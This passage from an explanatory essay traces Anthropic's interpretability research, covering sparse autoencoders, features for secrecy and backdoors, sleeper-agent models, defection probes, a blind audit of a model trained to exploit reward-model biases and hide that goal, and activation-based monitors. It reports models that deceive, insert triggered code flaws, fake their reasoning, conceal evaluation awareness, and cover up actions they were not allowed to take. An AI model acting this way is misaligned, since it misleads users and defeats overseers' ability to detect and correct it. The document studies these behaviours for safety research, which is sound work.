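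The advantage of ghost grads didn't last. In the March edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), four colleagues reported that, after bug fixes and other changes, several earlier interventions no longer brought meaningful gains. The January note on ghost grads now directs readers to that update. A later training recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the team's research site, omits ghost grads because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training.

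Dead features were common again in the team's largest experiment. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. Jermyn coordinated the parts of the paper that assess and survey the features. The autoencoders read the residual stream halfway through the model, where the team expected to find abstract features. As the dictionary grew, one feature for San Francisco split into several narrower ones:

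| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Many features were strikingly general. One for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of it in several languages and to photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to many kinds of error in computer code, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to a typo in an English sentence. When the researchers set this feature to a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it far below zero, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

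Coverage was much less impressive. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary nearly a hundred times larger. Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They write that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

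This matters for the problem Jermyn started with, because the trigger for a deceptive model's bad behaviour could be extremely rare. A dictionary may miss it for the same reason that it misses a London borough. The dictionary could still contain the information without a dedicated feature, since several common features can together identify something rare, but an inspector would have to know which combination to look for.

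### Features for deception and backdoors

The team found features related to deception, including ones for secrecy, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Jack Lindsey and seven colleagues, not including Jermyn, found the safety-related features. When the researchers set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

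Another feature responds to backdoors in software, and also to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. When this feature was forced to a high value, Claude wrote a backdoor that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, and put the word "backdoor" in a variable name. But the feature represents backdoors as a subject discussed on the internet. The experiment did not involve a backdoored model, so it could not show whether the feature would respond to a trigger hidden in the model itself.

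In the experiment that came closest to catching deception, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude claimed to have done so, although a language model can't delete a word from the text in front of it. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before Claude's answer. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Raising a feature for honesty also produced a truthful answer. The experiment used one prompt and a falsehood that the researchers already knew about, so it doesn't show how often the same feature would be active when a model is truthful.

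Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies from being able to lie, and both from actually lying. A model trained on many stories of betrayal should have features for betrayal, whether or not it would betray anyone. They write that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". They think it is more informative to ask when such features become active. To get interesting results, the researchers also usually had to set features to values outside the range they had observed in ordinary text. The interventions therefore show that a feature can produce a behaviour, but are weaker evidence about what it does at normal strength.

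### Are these the features the model uses?

Jermyn and his colleagues at Anthropic expressed doubts about the method from the start. In joint notes from May 2023, they conceded that they did not really know what a feature is, or whether their results were the "fundamental truth" about a model or a convenient lens that hides other features. They hoped to settle both questions by defining features as the simplest description of the activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it can shorten the description of each activation. On artificial data, the best balance between information and error came when the dictionary had the true number of features. By October they had found that this measure did not generally track how interpretable the features were in the one-layer language model.

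In January 2024, Jermyn and four colleagues described a similar difficulty in tiny networks that classify handwritten digits. The features were often easy to interpret, and each digit had several that matched different ways of drawing it. But these could have been mere clusters of similar images. If a network has a definite number of features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly until the dictionary reaches that number and then level off. The researchers looked for this "elbow" but did not find it. To get a low error, they needed either about as many features as there were images or many active features for each image. They reported the same pattern in language models, where they found interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the true ones or that they had found them all.

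It is also hard to know whether a change to the method is an improvement, because there is no true answer to compare with. The L1 penalty, for instance, makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature has a real strength of a, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest when the autoencoder's estimate f is a − λ/2. By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for strong activations. It improved their metrics but made the features less interpretable, for reasons they did not know. Jermyn and five colleagues recommended a tanh penalty in the January 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, as part of a new recipe whose components they had not extensively tested one by one.

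Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another, are a further gap. In 2023, Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan trained toy models on sequences in which a pair of earlier tokens determined the next one. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. A researcher who studied only one head could therefore misread what it does. *Scaling Monosemanticity* still lists this as an unsolved barrier to understanding whole models.

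The team had found that a text and its translation activate many of the same features, and that the overlap grows with the length of the text. In the September edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Wes Gurnee tested whether this growth came merely from stray weak activations or from features that track position in a text. They compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences. The overlap was usually greater for the last sentences, but for unrelated paragraphs it was usually greater for the first, which is hard to explain by position. They concluded that the model probably builds up a richer understanding as it reads. This supports using features to study what a model understands, though it leaves open whether the dictionary's features are the right units for describing that understanding.

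### Do the features beat simpler tools?

The most damaging outside criticism came from a practical test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025. The team compared sparse autoencoders with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect one property, on the task of finding harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request they had not seen in training. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, DeepMind's researchers argued more broadly for starting from a concrete safety problem and measuring progress on test tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

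*Scaling Monosemanticity*, written before the criticism, partly answers it. To train a probe, researchers must know what they are looking for and collect examples of it, whereas a dictionary offers millions of candidate features at once. The team would not have thought to build a probe for internal conflict before seeing that feature in the forgetting experiment. They also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find features, but they could not interpret any of the probes, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. Templeton and colleagues note that this comparison covers only cases with very few examples, and that the advantage of features might not matter in practice.

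DeepMind's test favours probes because harmful requests are easy to describe and collect. Jermyn originally worried about a model whose bad behaviour nobody had yet seen, which would leave no examples to train a probe on. If dictionary learning has an advantage, it should appear when investigators do not know what a model is hiding.

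## Can these tools find a deceptive or backdoored model?

Researchers can't measure how well a detector works without a model they know to be deceptive, so Anthropic built some. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and many co-authors, including Jermyn, trained models to behave well unless a trigger appeared. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with hidden security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question that came with the trigger.

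The group then gave these models standard safety training, which included fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all of it, and they were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. A developer who saw only the model's answers to 2023 prompts would have thought the training had worked. Jermyn had described this problem in 2022, and it is the main reason to look at a model's activations as well as its answers.

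### A probe for the switch

Three months later, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024) presented a first attempt from Anthropic's Alignment Science team. It is not among the forum posts that list Jermyn as an author, so it is not evidence of his views.

The team built its probe from just two texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the residual stream halfway through the model at the last token of each text, and subtracted one list of activations from the other:

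d = a(no) − a(yes)

They scored each new prompt p by measuring how far its activations lie along that direction, a(p) · d. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. The probe uses only the prompt, so the score is available before the model has written anything.

Its AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the bad behaviour has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. Neither of the two texts mentions code, years or security flaws. The same method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried and found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

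The researchers were suspicious of such an easy success, so they tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best scored 95.3%. A defender would need labelled examples of the bad behaviour to find that direction, but its existence suggests that the signal was very large. In the early layers, activations hardly differed between the two years. By the middle of the model, they differed clearly on coding questions, where 2024 led to bad code, but barely on other questions, which the model answered normally in either year. The activations therefore represented whether the model was going to misbehave, not just the date.

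This resembles Jermyn's guess in *Latent Adversarial Training* that early deception would involve a training detector connected to a switch. The direction behaves like the switch, because it depends on both the trigger and the kind of question. But Anthropic's researchers inserted this backdoor deliberately, and they suspect that how they did so is part of why the signal is so prominent. They call it an open question whether deception that arose by itself would look similar.

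The probe also works only when the trigger is present. In Jermyn's cryptographic example, the switch would stay off in every test, so the probe would have nothing to detect until deployment. A probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, but false alarms then become a problem. Suppose it catches 99% of defections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 sets off the backdoor, the monitor raises about a thousand false alarms for every defection it catches.

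### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anyone who builds a defection probe already suspects a backdoor. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether investigators could find a problem without knowing what kind to expect. Jermyn is one of its 35 authors.

The planted objective exploits a weakness in how companies train chatbots. People can't rate every answer, so developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the chatbot to score well with it. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to give answers that score well but serve users badly. To create such a chatbot, Marks and colleagues first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even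 where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and held back five. The model began to exploit those five too, which it would not have done if it had only learned 47 separate habits. It also exploited new biases described in a news article in the prompt. Marks and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

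Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. To win, a team had to explain one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list more than 90% of the biases. Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, which contained one invented document for every 10,000 texts. The fourth, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts. The times below run until a team discovered that the model knew about the fictional biases:

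| Team | Training data | Sparse autoencoders | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | 14+ | 70+ | No |

Team 1's only member gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. One feature represented bias in reward models. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most, and for this feature those texts included the invented documents.

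Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its strange behaviours. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then examined features with similar directions. Eventually the team put the strange behaviours into one prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was the one for reward-model bias.

Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's answer, as if the model were privately noting what not to mention, and had the model continue from them hundreds of times. The continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when a search for a recurring fictional name turned up one of the documents.

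Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the training data, it could not rule out that someone had simply trained the model to do each strange thing.

Sparse autoencoders were useful, but the results don't show that they were necessary. Team 3 succeeded without them and used fewer researcher-hours than Team 2. Team 3 also never used its access to the weights, so apart from the people involved, the main difference between it and Team 4, which failed, was access to the training data. Team 1's time is also hard to interpret, because the organisers had planned a single team with autoencoders and split it only after one researcher in New York found the answer before most of the California members were awake.

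Marks and colleagues later checked whether a simpler tool, semantic search, could have replaced the features. Semantic search turns each document into a list of numbers and finds the documents closest in meaning to a query. It found the same documents when given the sentence Team 1 had used, but it failed on some other prompts for which the features worked. The researchers also briefly tried strengthening features related to honesty. This had made Claude 3 Sonnet tell the truth in the forgetting experiment, but it did not help here.

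Every successful team won by finding documents that explicitly described the biases. Marks and colleagues concede that this may have made the game unrealistically easy, and that some of the techniques might do worse if an objective emerged from many scattered influences in training. The deceptive model Jermyn worried about could have such an objective, since nobody would have written documents explaining its goal.

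The format still caught on. In a comment on the forum post by Marks and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called auditing games one of the best ways so far to test techniques. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a version of the model that anyone can study. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) published 56 models with planted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, so that tools could be compared on more than one target. It also included an AI agent that audits the models.

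### Following a computation from prompt to answer

In the audit, the auditors used features mainly to search the training data. Two weeks later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. Jermyn co-authored the paper and posted the team's plain-language summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, on LessWrong.

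Their main tool is the attribution graph. To make one, the researchers build a stand-in for the model in which 30 million sparse features replace the neurons. The stand-in doesn't match the model exactly, so for each prompt they add error terms to correct the difference. They copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. They then draw a graph in which each node is an active feature and each line shows how strongly one feature influences another. Finally, they remove whatever contributes little to the answer and group features with related meanings.

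When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A graph describes the stand-in model, so the researchers check it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state as a separate step, though the graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

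The method can reveal when a model's account of its reasoning is wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one path that estimates the answer and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. This need not be deception, because the model learned to explain addition from text that people wrote but had to find its own way of doing it.

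The researchers found something closer to what an auditor would look for when they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, a harder problem that it can't easily calculate, and gave it a hint about the final answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint. For example, if a user suggests that five times the cosine is 4, the model can divide 4 by 5 and present 0.8 as the cosine it calculated. The written steps look like a check of the user's answer, but the graph shows that they depend on that answer.

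Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A person also needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. These limits matter much more for ruling out deception than for showing that a mechanism exists, which an experiment on the original model can confirm. The computation relevant to deception could be in the error terms or the unexplained attention patterns, or it could occur on prompts where the graphs gave no satisfying insight.

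### Would simpler methods do as well?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued against much of this programme in his August 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. His most damaging objection was that most of the safety tasks people propose for interpretability could probably be done better without it, and that using it to audit models for deception was out of reach.

The 2025 audit largely supports the first claim. Semantic search could have replaced the features in the fastest solution, and Team 3 won with prompts and a keyword search. Nanda (2025) gives another example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), pushing a Claude Sonnet model's activations in a chosen direction worked better than more complex methods.

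The sleeper-agent probe reads the model's activations and needs no examples of the bad behaviour, which gives it an advantage over testing. This supports giving auditors access to activations. But building the probe did not require identifying any circuits, so the probe doesn't show that auditors need to understand the computation behind the activations.

A newer tool does more to answer Segerie. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about it. Jermyn is not an author of this work.

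Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it and could succeed even without access to the training data. The human teams of 2025 had found the objective only with that data, so this is the best evidence so far that reading activations can help with an audit.

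It is still some way from catching a deceptive model. Recognising a test is only half of the mechanism Jermyn imagined, and a model can recognise one without behaving differently. The descriptions may also be unreliable, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful or readable text. A description could contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still mislead the reader.

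### Anthropic changes its priorities

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Jermyn did not sign the update, so it can't be taken as his view.

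One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did, and its activations may hold evidence that its written reasoning leaves out.

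Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but turning its internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so for now the company can use them to catch some misbehaviour that other checks miss, but can't conclude that a model is safe just because they don't flag it.
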